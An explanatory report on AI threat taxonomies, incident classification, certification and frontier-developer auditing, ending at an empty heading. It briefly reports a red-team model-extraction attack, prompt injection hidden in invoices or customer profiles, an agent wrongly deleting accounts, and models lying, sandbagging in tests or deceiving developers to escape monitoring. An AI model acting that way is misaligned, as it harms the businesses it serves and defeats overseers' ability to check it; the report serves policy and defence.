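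An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can reasonably remain valid when a company replaces its model, because it covers how the company manages such changes. If the company tests the new model, records the results and has a manager approve the release, it has followed the process the auditors certified, even though the new model may give worse answers than the old one.

A test of the product's behaviour loses its value sooner. Suppose a company replaces the model behind its chatbot every two months. A yearly test covers one of the six versions customers use that year, and quarterly tests cover at most four. A customer who sees the certificate may be using a version that nobody outside the company has tested.

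Changes to the application matter too, even when the model stays the same. Suppose an assessor tests an AI assistant that can read a company's invoices, and a month later the company lets it pay them. A mistake or a hidden instruction in an invoice could now cost the company money. The certificate would need to list the model version, the assistant's permissions and its main instructions, and state which changes require a new test.

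The AI Act has a rule of this kind. Official certificates for biometric systems can last up to four years, but a provider needs a new assessment if it substantially modifies the system. The difficult cases are changes the provider considers too small to count as substantial.

Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of technology products, certifies a named version of a product. When the maker changes the product, it can submit an analysis of which security features the change affects. The certifier can extend the certificate to the new version if the change is minor, but a major change requires a new evaluation. This works fairly well for conventional software, where engineers can often trace which parts a change affects. Further training of a language model can alter its answers on subjects the developer never meant to change, so a certifier would have less reason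 to accept such an analysis without repeating the tests. Repeating automated tests may take only hours, but specialists looking for new ways to attack the model could need weeks, and by then the company may have replaced the model again.

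## What is missing when AI threats have no agreed taxonomy?

A certifier who retests a model after every change still has to decide which dangers to test for, and there are dozens of lists to choose from. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* describes a database of more than 1,700 risks drawn from 74 frameworks. In December 2025 the count was just over 1,600 risks from 65 frameworks, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). The number of lists shows wide interest, but also that few writers have been content to use someone else's categories.

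### What would make a taxonomy settled

A taxonomy is settled when its categories are stable and widely shared, and different people apply them in the same way. Five tests make this easier to check.

| Test | A list passes if | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Every entry is the same kind of thing | One entry is an attack and another is the damage it causes |
| Boundaries | A written rule decides between neighbouring entries | A wrong answer fits both "misinformation" and "malfunction" |
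| Agreement | People working separately choose the same entry | Two analysts file one incident in different places |
| Cases | Each entry rests on enough observed events | An entry rests only on a thought experiment |
| Stability | Old labels keep their meaning in new editions | A new edition moves many old incidents to other entries |

*SoK* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to cyberattacks, cites the periodic table as a good taxonomy. Every atom belongs to exactly one element, and a chemist can count its protons to find out which. No list of attacks or accidents works that well. Even ATT&CK split one of its main categories in April 2026, so a threat taxonomy can only be more or less settled.

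### Measuring agreement with kappa

Suppose two analysts separately sort 100 AI incidents into attacks, misuse and malfunctions, and choose the same category for 70 of them. Some of those matches could be luck. The first analyst labeled 60 incidents as attacks, 20 as misuse and 20 as malfunctions, while the second's counts were 50, 25 and 25. If both had assigned labels at random in these proportions, they would still have matched on 40 incidents on average (0.60 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.40).

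Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, subtracts the matches expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The analysts' observed agreement was 0.70 and the agreement expected by chance was 0.40, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.5. This means they achieved half of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. On a widely used scale, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial".

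Labels such as "moderate" for kappa, a measure of agreement between analysts, are only conventions, and moderate agreement can be too low for some purposes. If one analyst would count 50 attacks in a set of incidents and another would count 60, switching from the first analyst to the second between years would make attacks appear to rise even if the incidents were the same.

Kappa also depends on how researchers treat small disagreements. For *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters scored seven mechanisms for governing AI systems on a four-point scale. They gave five the same score and differed by one point on the other two. Kappa was 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally and 0.74 when small ones counted less. With so few ratings, one more match would have raised the 0.74 to 0.87. A publisher that reports a kappa should also report the formula and the number of cases.

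### How well people agree about AI incidents

The best result comes from a narrow task. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) examined 156 failures in the computer services that run AI models. Raters chose among four technical causes, such as an infrastructure fault or a misconfigured model. Two people first tested a draft rulebook on about a fifth of the incidents, and the researchers then refined it. When raters later relabelled 31 incidents without seeing the first labels, agreement (kappa) was 0.89.

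Agreement is weaker on broader questions. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 AI incidents involving children. Its coders separately classified a random sample of 150. Before they discussed their differences, their agreement was acceptable on the type of harm but only moderate on how the system had failed. This may be because public reports usually describe the harm, while evidence of the cause may stay in a company's private records.

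Harm can be difficult to classify too. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) describes a test in which three designers of a taxonomy of AI security incidents applied it to five cases. They disagreed most about the harm. Their average score was 0.71 on the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels two coders share by the number of labels either of them used. The index does not correct for chance agreement, so its scores are not directly comparable with kappa. The designers of a taxonomy also probably agree more than other coders would, because they remember what they meant by each category.

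Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies for the 24 risks in MIT's taxonomy. Agreement between human coders on whether a text mentioned any AI risk at all ranged from 0.43 to 0.72 (kappa), and choosing among 24 risks gives coders more ways to disagree.

Some researchers use language models to classify incidents because doing it by hand is slow. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared a model's labels with human labels for 300 harms from news reports, using MIT's seven broad domains. The model scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) had a model classify each incident three times and kept any category that came up at least twice. But a model can make the same mistake each time, and a good match with one team's labels shows only that the model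 applies the categories as that team does. None of these results shows how well independent people agree on which of MIT's 24 narrower risks an incident belongs to.

### Five lists with different units

The lists that AI developers and security teams consult differ in what they count.

| List | What it classifies | Number of categories | Evidence behind the entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's adversarial machine-learning taxonomy | Attacks on machine-learning systems | Several sets, including four attacker goals for generative AI in the 2025 edition | Mostly published research on attacks |
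| MITRE ATLAS | What attackers do to AI systems | 16 tactics and 101 techniques in May 2026 | Research, exercises and real attacks |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Risks that other documents describe | 7 domains and 24 subdomains | 74 frameworks |
| MLCommons' hazard categories | Harmful answers from a chatbot | 12 in the first full version of its safety benchmark | Expert judgement about which answers are harmful |
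| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | Severe risks from the most capable models | 4 named risks, plus any others a developer identifies | Expert and political judgement |

MIT's repository has the widest scope because it combines other people's lists. Its separate causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it happened before or after the system's release. But its main taxonomy mixes different kinds of entries. "Dangerous capabilities" is about what an AI system can do, "weapons and cyberattacks" is about what people do with it, and "competitive dynamics" is about developers and states that race ahead at the expense of safety. All three entries would fit a case in which a company rushes out a model that can write attack software and a criminal uses it to shut down a hospital's computers.

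The overlap does little harm in planning, because each entry suggests a different precaution, but it becomes a problem when somebody adds up the risks. In a companion survey to the study by Saeri and colleagues, 272 experts estimated the dangers for 2025 to 2030 if AI development continued as usual. For 18 of the 24 risks, they put the probability of a catastrophic outcome, such as over a million deaths, above 10%. If these were 18 independent dangers at 10% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%, but it could be much lower if several entries describe the same disaster.

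### One incident under all five

Suppose an online shop tells an AI agent to remove duplicate customer accounts. The agent's language model wrongly reports that 4,000 accounts are duplicates, and the agent deletes them. The model may have made the mistake on its own, or an attacker may have caused it by hiding an instruction in a customer profile.

| List | The model made a mistake | An attacker caused the mistake |
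|---|---|---|
| NIST's taxonomy | Outside the list | Indirect prompt injection |
| MITRE ATLAS | Outside the list | Prompt injection, then use of the agent's tools |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Lack of capability, false information or overreliance | Security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| MLCommons | No matching hazard | No matching hazard |
| EU code | Too small to be one of the named risks | Too small to be one of the named risks |

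If records were deleted this way 100 times in a year and attackers were responsible for 10 of the cases, an analyst using ATLAS would count 10 incidents, one using MIT's list would count 100, and one using MLCommons' categories would count none. All three would have counted correctly, but a manager who saw only the totals might conclude that one of the lists was wrong, or that deleted records were hardly a problem.

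If the shop restored the accounts from a backup ten minutes later, it might not have had an "incident". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the available definitions. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, accepts events that nearly caused harm. The definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, requires actual harm. Sidhu and colleagues also ask how to count one fault that appears in many places. If the same model deletes accounts at 300 shops, one database could record a single incident and another 300.

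### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS has the clearest unit of the five, because every technique is something an attacker does. It began in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE developed with Microsoft and others. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* explains that 14 of its 16 tactics come from ATT&CK, so security teams knew most of them from the start. The other two deal with AI itself. "AI Model Access" covers how an attacker reaches a model, for instance by sending it questions or obtaining its files. "AI Attack Staging" covers preparation, such as building a copy of the model to practise on.

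In a 2020 exercise, Microsoft's red team, a group of employees who imitate attackers, targeted an internal model that allocated cloud computing resources. They sent the model enough queries to build a working copy, then looked for inputs that the copy handled wrongly. Those inputs made the original model approve requests it should have refused.

MITRE accepts weaker evidence for ATLAS than for ATT&CK, but labels it. Since September 2025, it has marked a technique as "feasible" if it worked in research, "demonstrated" if it worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker used it in a real incident. CyberDefenders describes the case studies in ATLAS as real attacks rather than hypotheticals, but the first example it gives is the Microsoft exercise. Only the "realized" techniques show what criminals are already doing, though a team preparing for the next few years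 has reason to read the others too.

ATLAS is much less stable than its borrowed structure suggests.

| Release | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 30 | 17 | 15 |
| September 2025 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| May 2026 | 101 | About 70 | 57 |

ATLAS gained 36 techniques in almost four years and another 35 in the next eight months. MITRE (2021) gives the earliest figures, and a data file from MITRE (2026) confirms the latest count. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that much of the recent work concerned language models and agents. MITRE now releases ATLAS monthly, far more often than ATT&CK.

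With faster releases, defenders learn about new attacks sooner, but the two catalogues are harder to keep consistent. ATT&CK split its Defense Evasion tactic in April, but CyberDefenders still lists it as a single tactic in the ATLAS release of 27 May. A company that uses both catalogues would need to translate between the old category and the new ones.

### Why AI safety is harder to classify

Security catalogues can organise entries around an attacker, who has a goal and takes steps that analysts can often reconstruct afterwards. But many AI harms have no attacker. When a medical chatbot recommends the wrong dose, the cause could be poor training data, an unclear question, a badly designed screen, or a doctor who did not check the answer. Analysts could agree on every fact and still disagree about which cause to classify the harm by.

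Researchers have also observed few or no cases of the most serious harms. Saeri and colleagues point out that many AI risks have not yet occurred, so there are no base rates to show how often they happen. A clean record is weak evidence of safety when the possible damage is extreme. If 1,000 AI systems run for a year without a catastrophe, the true rate could still be as high as 3 catastrophes per 1,000 systems a year, at the 95% confidence level. Waiting for enough cases to define the category properly would be unacceptable if each case killed thousands of people.

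Expert surveys can fill part of this gap quickly, but experts can share a mistaken belief, as OWASP's contributors did about prompt injection. When a risk has no cases yet, nobody can check the experts' estimate against events.

Taxonomies also become outdated as AI gains new capabilities. Sidhu and colleagues note that a taxonomy based on the technology in use before transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, would now put most incidents under "other". Frequent revision avoids this but makes it harder to compare years. MIT's main taxonomy had 23 subdomains in its first version and now has 24. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents from the news, uses MIT's taxonomy but lists 25. Anyone combining the two sources would have to find out where the extra category came from.

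Some disagreements are about values, so more data would not resolve them. Under a guideline in American employment law, a hiring process may be discriminatory if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Suppose a system shortlists 50 of 100 men and 41 of 100 women with similar qualifications. The women's rate is 82% of the men's, so the system passes. One expert Roberts and Ziosi interviewed said that a standard based on this rule would be illegal to use in Britain under British equality laws. Two raters could agree that the system rejected nine more women than men and still disagree about whether to record a harm.

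A standards committee can avoid such a dispute by choosing a narrower concept. Roberts and Ziosi cite an ISO and IEC report that treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and does not deal directly with fairness. This makes bias easier to measure, but a system can accurately predict which applicants past managers would have hired and still repeat those managers' prejudices.

### What still works without agreement

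Coverage claims need a settled taxonomy because coverage is measured as a share of the listed threats. A testing tool that covered all 66 ATLAS techniques in September 2025 would have covered 65% of the 101 techniques listed in May 2026, assuming the original 66 all remained on the list. The tool would be no worse, but its customers would have learned that the earlier 100% left out attacks nobody had catalogued. A claim to cover "all AI risks" is even weaker, because there is no agreed total to measure it against.

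Unclear boundaries between categories can also change rankings based on incidents. Suppose that, of 100 incidents, 40 are clearly prompt injection, 35 clearly involve an agent with too much freedom to act, and 25 fit either description. Prompt injection leads 65 to 35 if all the unclear cases are assigned to it, but trails 40 to 60 if none are. Collecting more incidents would not fix this if the same share remained unclear. Unclear categories may be one of several reasons why expert and incident rankings differ. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared the two and found a kappa of only 0.20, with an uncertainty range that included no agreement beyond chance.

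Certificates are also hard to compare without an agreed taxonomy. One assessor might test whether attackers can make a bank's chatbot reveal account details, while another tests whether a rival bank's chatbot gives false mortgage advice. Both banks could receive a certificate for "AI risk management", but customers could not use the certificates to decide which chatbot was safer, because that would require both assessors to test the same dangers in the same way.

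Process rules depend less on shared categories. A standard can require a company to name someone who can stop a release, test each new version, and record what went wrong. *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) contrasts these rules with outcome standards, which set a performance level that a system must reach. Process rules are easier to verify, but companies can follow them superficially. A company must also decide which dangers to look for, and the rules will not correct it if it overlooks one.

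Disclosure can begin without an agreed list too, although the results are uneven. Saeri and colleagues found that 32 of the world's 100 largest companies publicly acknowledged no AI risk. Of the general-purpose AI developers in the sample, 85% acknowledged discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. A company may manage a risk without writing about it, and the sample leaves out several leading developers because they are not publicly traded. But readers cannot tell from a company's silence whether it dismissed a danger or never considered it.

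The researchers recommend that companies report on a standard set of risks, plus others that suit their industry and role in AI. The set does not have to be a perfect taxonomy. If two risks overlap, a company can describe the same precaution under both. If the set is incomplete, outsiders could still compare companies' answers about the risks it includes, and an open question at the end could reveal others.

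Incident reporting can work without agreed categories for the reports, but it needs a clear rule about what to report. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by actual harm, such as a death or serious damage to property. California's SB 53 also covers some events before anyone is hurt, such as a frontier model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. A company could therefore have to report an event in California that would not meet the European definition.

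Sidhu and colleagues consider conflicting definitions a greater problem than multiple taxonomies, because a definition determines a company's duties. Several taxonomies can usefully describe one incident. The AI Incident Database hosts some taxonomies that sort incidents by cause and others that sort them by harm, although nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. Later analysts can reclassify an incident if the report includes the model version, the agent's permissions, the sequence of events and the damage. Most of that evidence is lost if the company records only "misinformation".

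### Did ATT&CK and CVE have the same problem?

ATT&CK and CVE both became useful before anyone had finished classifying their subjects. ATT&CK, for example, was already popular before it had a tactic for destructive attacks. A list of AI threats probably doesn't have to be complete before people can use it either.

From the beginning, every technique in ATT&CK described something an attacker did inside a computer system, and MITRE could learn from many reported break-ins, few of them disastrous. ATLAS has successfully defined its techniques the same way and has a growing collection of cases, so the comparison with ATT&CK works fairly well for AI security. It works less well for a catastrophe that has never happened, or for harms with no attacker.

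CVE needed even less agreement, because it numbers individual flaws and leaves others to classify them. MITRE's catalogue of weakness types first appeared in 2006, seven years after CVE. AI safety researchers could likewise give each incident or harmful behaviour a permanent number before anyone agrees on its category. People comparing two databases could then at least tell when both described the same event.

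A shared list of AI flaws would still need a rule for deciding what gets its own number. CVE lists a flaw separately if engineers can fix it independently of other flaws, which works for two bugs in separate lines of code. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice about both medicines and cleaning products, it is hard to say whether it has one flaw or two, because its developer may try to fix both problems with one round of training, which may also change other answers.

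### Should formal bodies wait for agreement?

Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 standards experts for a 2025 working paper on a related question. They deliberately chose people with different positions, partly because those who write standards have an interest in writing more of them. Besides weak incentives to adopt AI standards, the interviewees described three main problems: formal bodies are poorly suited to disputes about values, many affected groups cannot afford to take part, and the technology changes faster than committees can agree.

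Some interviewees said that efforts to widen participation slowed the work, because newcomers reopened questions that a committee had almost settled. A new participant needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process, one interviewee estimated, and a developer could release several new models in that time.

Roberts and Ziosi reject replacing the formal bodies with newer organisations, because governments already rely on formal standards and companies need outside pressure to limit harm to others. They also doubt that faster procedures at the formal bodies would be enough, since these could weaken the consensus that gives the bodies their authority and would still be slower than an industry consortium.

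They advise dividing the work. Bodies such as ISO should standardise "trailing-edge" issues, which are well understood, and concentrate on general management and process rules. Consortia and government AI safety institutes should handle "leading-edge" issues, such as how to test the newest models. MLCommons, for example, could supply the questions for a test that an ISO standard requires. MLCommons already has a formal link with the ISO and IEC committee on AI, but based on the interviews, the committee's relationships with the safety institutes seemed weak.

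The study covers only fairness in large language models, and Roberts and Ziosi say that this case is not meant to represent all of advanced AI. Fairness is unusual because experts have studied bias for years and can observe many examples, but people disagree about what counts as fair. Almost everyone agrees that it would be terrible if an AI system helped someone make a biological weapon, but there are few cases to study. Formal bodies might therefore find it easier than with fairness to agree on what to prevent, but harder to agree on how to test for it.

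Interviews are better at revealing problems than at measuring how common they are. The paper recommends a continuing role for ISO, which supported the research with a grant, but it also criticises the formal bodies at length.

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that international standards are crucial for developing the most advanced AI safely, and that government safety institutes should help write them. It compares three groups of countries that could do this work.

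| Group | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suitable example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 11 original signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI, including the EU | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for advanced models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| A global group like the ISO and IEC committee | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for understanding how models work |

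These ratings are the paper's judgements, not measurements, but they show why the choice is difficult. The group best placed to set a safety threshold quickly would have the least authority over countries outside it. A threshold written without China, for example, might do little to restrain Chinese developers.

As a compromise, Schiff suggests that standards bodies publish "living standards" and set up rapid-response groups to update them. That could keep the formal bodies involved in new problems, but frequent updates would give small organisations less time to read each draft and object.

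The case for waiting is strongest when early mistakes would be hard to undo and a delay would do little harm. A premature standard on fairness, for example, could build one country's values into products sold everywhere. But for the most severe risks, a long delay could be worse than a flawed first test. Roberts and Ziosi would let consortia and safety institutes write that test, which seems sensible as long as someone independent of the developers checks their work.

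## How are frontier developers' safety claims checked without an agreed standard?

By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks, so outsiders at least had written promises to check. In 2026 several governments began to ask for independent auditors to check them. Auditors normally compare a company with a standard written by someone else, but for severe AI risks they mostly have to use the company's own framework.

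### What the frameworks share

Most frameworks have four parts. Capability thresholds describe what a model must be able to do before the company treats it as dangerous. Evaluations test how close a model is to a threshold. Safeguards are the protections a model needs once it reaches a threshold, and governance rules specify who makes the decision.

A developer may fear that its model could help someone make a biological weapon. It might set its threshold at substantial help to a person with an ordinary science degree. To test for this, it could ask biologists to question the model and judge whether its answers go beyond what a textbook offers. If they do, the developer might add filters that block such answers. It might also better protect the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, because someone who stole them could run the model without the filters. A committee or the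 chief executive then decides whether the test results and safeguards justify release.

The frameworks differ in the risks they cover. Meta's framework of February 2025 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that policies from companies such as OpenAI, Meta and Amazon fully covered information security but only partly covered misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, and social effects such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

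Most thresholds are described in words, but xAI's August 2025 framework included some numbers. One of its conditions for release was that a model should lie in fewer than half of cases on MASK, a public test of whether models say things they "believe" to be false when pressured. Auditors can check a number more easily than a description, but a model that lied in 49% of cases would still have met this condition.

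The companies also disagree about what to do when a model is dangerous and its safeguards are not ready. Some, including Anthropic since February 2026, make their duty to stop depend partly on what competitors do.

### When the company sets the test

An auditor who compares each developer with its own promises can report more breaches at the one whose models get far more scrutiny. For example, one developer might promise four weeks of outside testing for every model and keep that promise for five of the six models it releases in a year. Another might promise "appropriate testing" and give each of its six models two days with its own staff. The auditor would report one breach at the first developer and none at the second. If customers and journalists count breaches, companies have a reason to promise less.

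Employees who test their own company's models also face pressure, according to Brundage and colleagues, to narrow their tests or approve a model early so that it can launch on time. They compare this with the 737 MAX, where Boeing certified too much of its own work and commercial pressure overrode safety concerns. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

### Scoring companies from outside

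Several groups have tried to compare developers by applying the same criteria to all of them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed marking scheme to score 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about eight promises that companies began making to the Biden administration in 2023. These promises included outside testing before release and protection for the weights of unreleased models. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and the average was 52%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

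A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence. A company could protect its weights well and say little about how, because the details would help thieves. The low scores on security are therefore weaker evidence of bad practice than low scores on something a company could safely publish, such as the limits of its models.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the texts of twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries where accidents can kill many people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practice on each criterion from the other frameworks would have scored only 52%. Nearly all the companies failed to quantify the risk they would accept or to set a capability threshold for pausing development.

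The best scores in the two studies differ because the researchers asked different questions. Wang and colleagues scored companies on whether they had shown that they kept some fairly general promises, and the best score was 83%. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, which compared the companies' promises with good risk management elsewhere, the best score was 35%. A developer that faithfully followed a weak policy could do well in the first study and badly in the second.

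The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, uses a panel of experts instead of a fixed marking scheme. Its AI Safety Index of July 2025 graded seven companies on 33 indicators. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. No company got better than a D for its plans to control AI systems once they match or exceed human abilities. The institute campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023, so a developer could reasonably question its choice of indicators. All three studies also depend heavily on what companies disclose.

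### The EU's code of practice

The EU has gone further towards a common text. Its AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet them. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models, which the Act treats as a possible source of "systemic risk".

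A developer that signs the safety chapter agrees to write a framework, assess at least the four risks the code names, and send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each covered model. The four risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer has searched for suitable evaluators and found none.

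Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the first signatories of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Until a harmonised standard exists, signatories can follow the code as a recognised way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Companies that refuse to sign must still comply and show this in another way.

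The code gives checkers a list of risks and a set of documents to ask for, neither of which they had before. Brundage and colleagues found that the code fully covers three of their four risk categories and partly covers the fourth, social effects. But each developer still decides what levels of risk are acceptable and has to justify them to the AI Office, so two signatories could set different limits for the same risk.

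### Four levels of assurance

Outsiders can't fully check a developer's safety claims from public documents, because some of the evidence about a model's safety would also help people misuse it. Brundage and colleagues propose audits in which independent experts see the confidential evidence and publish their conclusions. The auditors would verify the developer's claims and evaluate its practices against its own policies, the law and good industry practice.

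The audits would cover four categories of risk:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | A criminal uses a model to write attack software |
| Unintended behaviour | An agent permanently deletes important files |
| Information security | A spy steals a model's weights |
| Emergent social phenomena | A user becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot |

Brundage and colleagues tested the list against the 300 most recent cases in the AI Incident Database. They report that it covered all of them except those that did little harm or involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars. The test is fairly easy to pass, because categories this wide can cover almost anything. The list also deliberately leaves out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills they hand over to AI.

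An audit of one product can be accurate and still mislead. A developer might let auditors examine its public chatbot while its own engineers use a more capable model with fewer restrictions. Or the public service might be well protected against intruders while the model's weights are stored on a poorly guarded server. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to look at the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

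How much of this an audit covers would depend on its AI Assurance Level (AAL).

| Level | Length | Main access | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with and without filters, plus a small amount of internal information | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the systems' inner workings, test records, decision records and staff in several departments | Hidden models, sophisticated fraud, and problems outside the sample |
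| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and inspections at short notice | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Only AAL-1 was achievable when the paper came out in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues count a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, among the first audits at that level. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in common methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. They thought AAL-3 looked very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but that with large investments soon, AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. AAL-4 is meant for cases such as an agreement between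 the United States and China, where each side would assume the other might cheat.

The paper recommends AAL-1 for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It roughly estimates that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the two higher levels several million dollars a year. These costs are small for the largest developers. The proposal does not fully apply to models whose weights anyone can download, because their developers cannot control or monitor every copy.

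Brundage and colleagues also want a body to oversee the auditors. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit that Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The AI oversight body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over the body's standards.

### One claim at the first two levels

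Suppose a developer claims that its new model cannot reliably carry out a novel cyberattack, and that its framework therefore does not require stronger safeguards.

At AAL-1, a small team has three weeks to connect to several versions of the model, switch off the filters, and run tests. It gives the model 300 tasks that resemble steps in a cyberattack, and the model completes none of them. If the tasks are a fair sample of what attackers would try, the model's true success rate is probably below 1%, at the 95% confidence level. The team can report finding no evidence that the model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks.

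But criminals would have more than three weeks, and they might give the model better tools or more effective instructions. The team has also taken the developer's word for most other things, including which version customers will get.

At AAL-2, auditors spend several months and can check what the developer tells them. Suppose the developer reports that its model passed all 40 of the developer's own tests, and the auditors repeat 10 of them, chosen at random. If the developer misreported 4 of the 40 results, there is about a 70% chance that the sample includes at least one of them. If it misreported only one, the chance is 25%. The auditors also look for signs that the model deliberately performed badly in tests, and compare the tested model's statistical behaviour with that of the version customers use. They read the record of the release decision and interview the people involved.

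| Question | After AAL-1 | After AAL-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Did a short outside test find the dangerous ability? | No | No, and longer, targeted tests did not either |
| Did the developer run its own tests as described? | The auditors take its word | Yes, in the sample they repeated |
| Is this the model that customers use? | The auditors take its word | Yes, as far as the comparison shows |
| Did the developer follow its own release rule? | The documents suggest so | Yes, according to records and interviews |
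| Is there a more dangerous model inside the company? | Unknown | Unknown |
| Was the threshold in the right place? | No agreed standard to judge by | No agreed standard to judge by |

Auditors with more access can answer questions of fact better, but access does not settle whether the developer's threshold for stronger safeguards is low enough. If that threshold is an attack that could black out a whole country, a model that can shut down one hospital falls below it, and an auditor with any level of access can confirm that the developer followed its rule.

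### California and Illinois

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which Mondaq describes as the first laws in the country to set rules for who may audit AI. Nine days later, he ordered state officials to carry out parts of them sooner.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2026 | Recommendations due on placing verifiers inside frontier developers and on a "kill switch" that the government has verified |
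| 1 January 2027 | SB 813 takes effect |
| 1 May 2027 | Criteria due for state-approved verifiers |
| 1 May or 1 December 2027 | Register of auditors due to open (Mondaq's account gives both dates) |
| 1 January 2029 | Only registered auditors may carry out the audits covered |

AB 1405 requires anyone who audits the controls a company needs to comply with California's AI laws to register. Auditors may not take a job if a financial, business or personal interest would likely impair their objectivity, and they may not evaluate their own earlier work. They also may not assign anyone who was responsible for the matter at the client in the previous 12 months. They must keep their reports and the supporting documents for at least ten years. Each report must state its limits and whether the company followed its internal safety standards.

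SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier, in which auditors that demonstrate expertise in AI risks can become "independent verification organisations". The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, says these organisations must remain independent of the companies they assess. To keep the status, they must report every year on their methods and on any funding that bears on their independence.

Neither law requires AI companies to have an audit, but the courts give them an incentive to get one. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. Mondaq considers the phrase unclear but thinks courts may treat an audit as a point in the company's favour. This protection is weaker than the legal defence Texas offers companies that follow a recognised framework, and it lets a judge ask how thorough the audit was.

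Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. It also requires them to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, update it annually, and report on new models before deploying them. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to study the licensing of auditors, and the Transparency Coalition expects a bill there in early 2027. Australia announced in November 2026 that it would pass a law requiring frontier developers to allow independent evaluation, though Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not yet published a draft.

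These laws still leave much of the content to the developers. California's SB 53, which Illinois and New York have used as a model, lets each company design its own risk management and then gives public bodies ways to verify its claims. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this approach as a way to gather evidence while nobody knows enough to write good detailed rules. A premature rule might lock in an ineffective test. The argument is good for the first few years, provided that someone later uses the evidence to write firmer requirements.

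### The White House Accord

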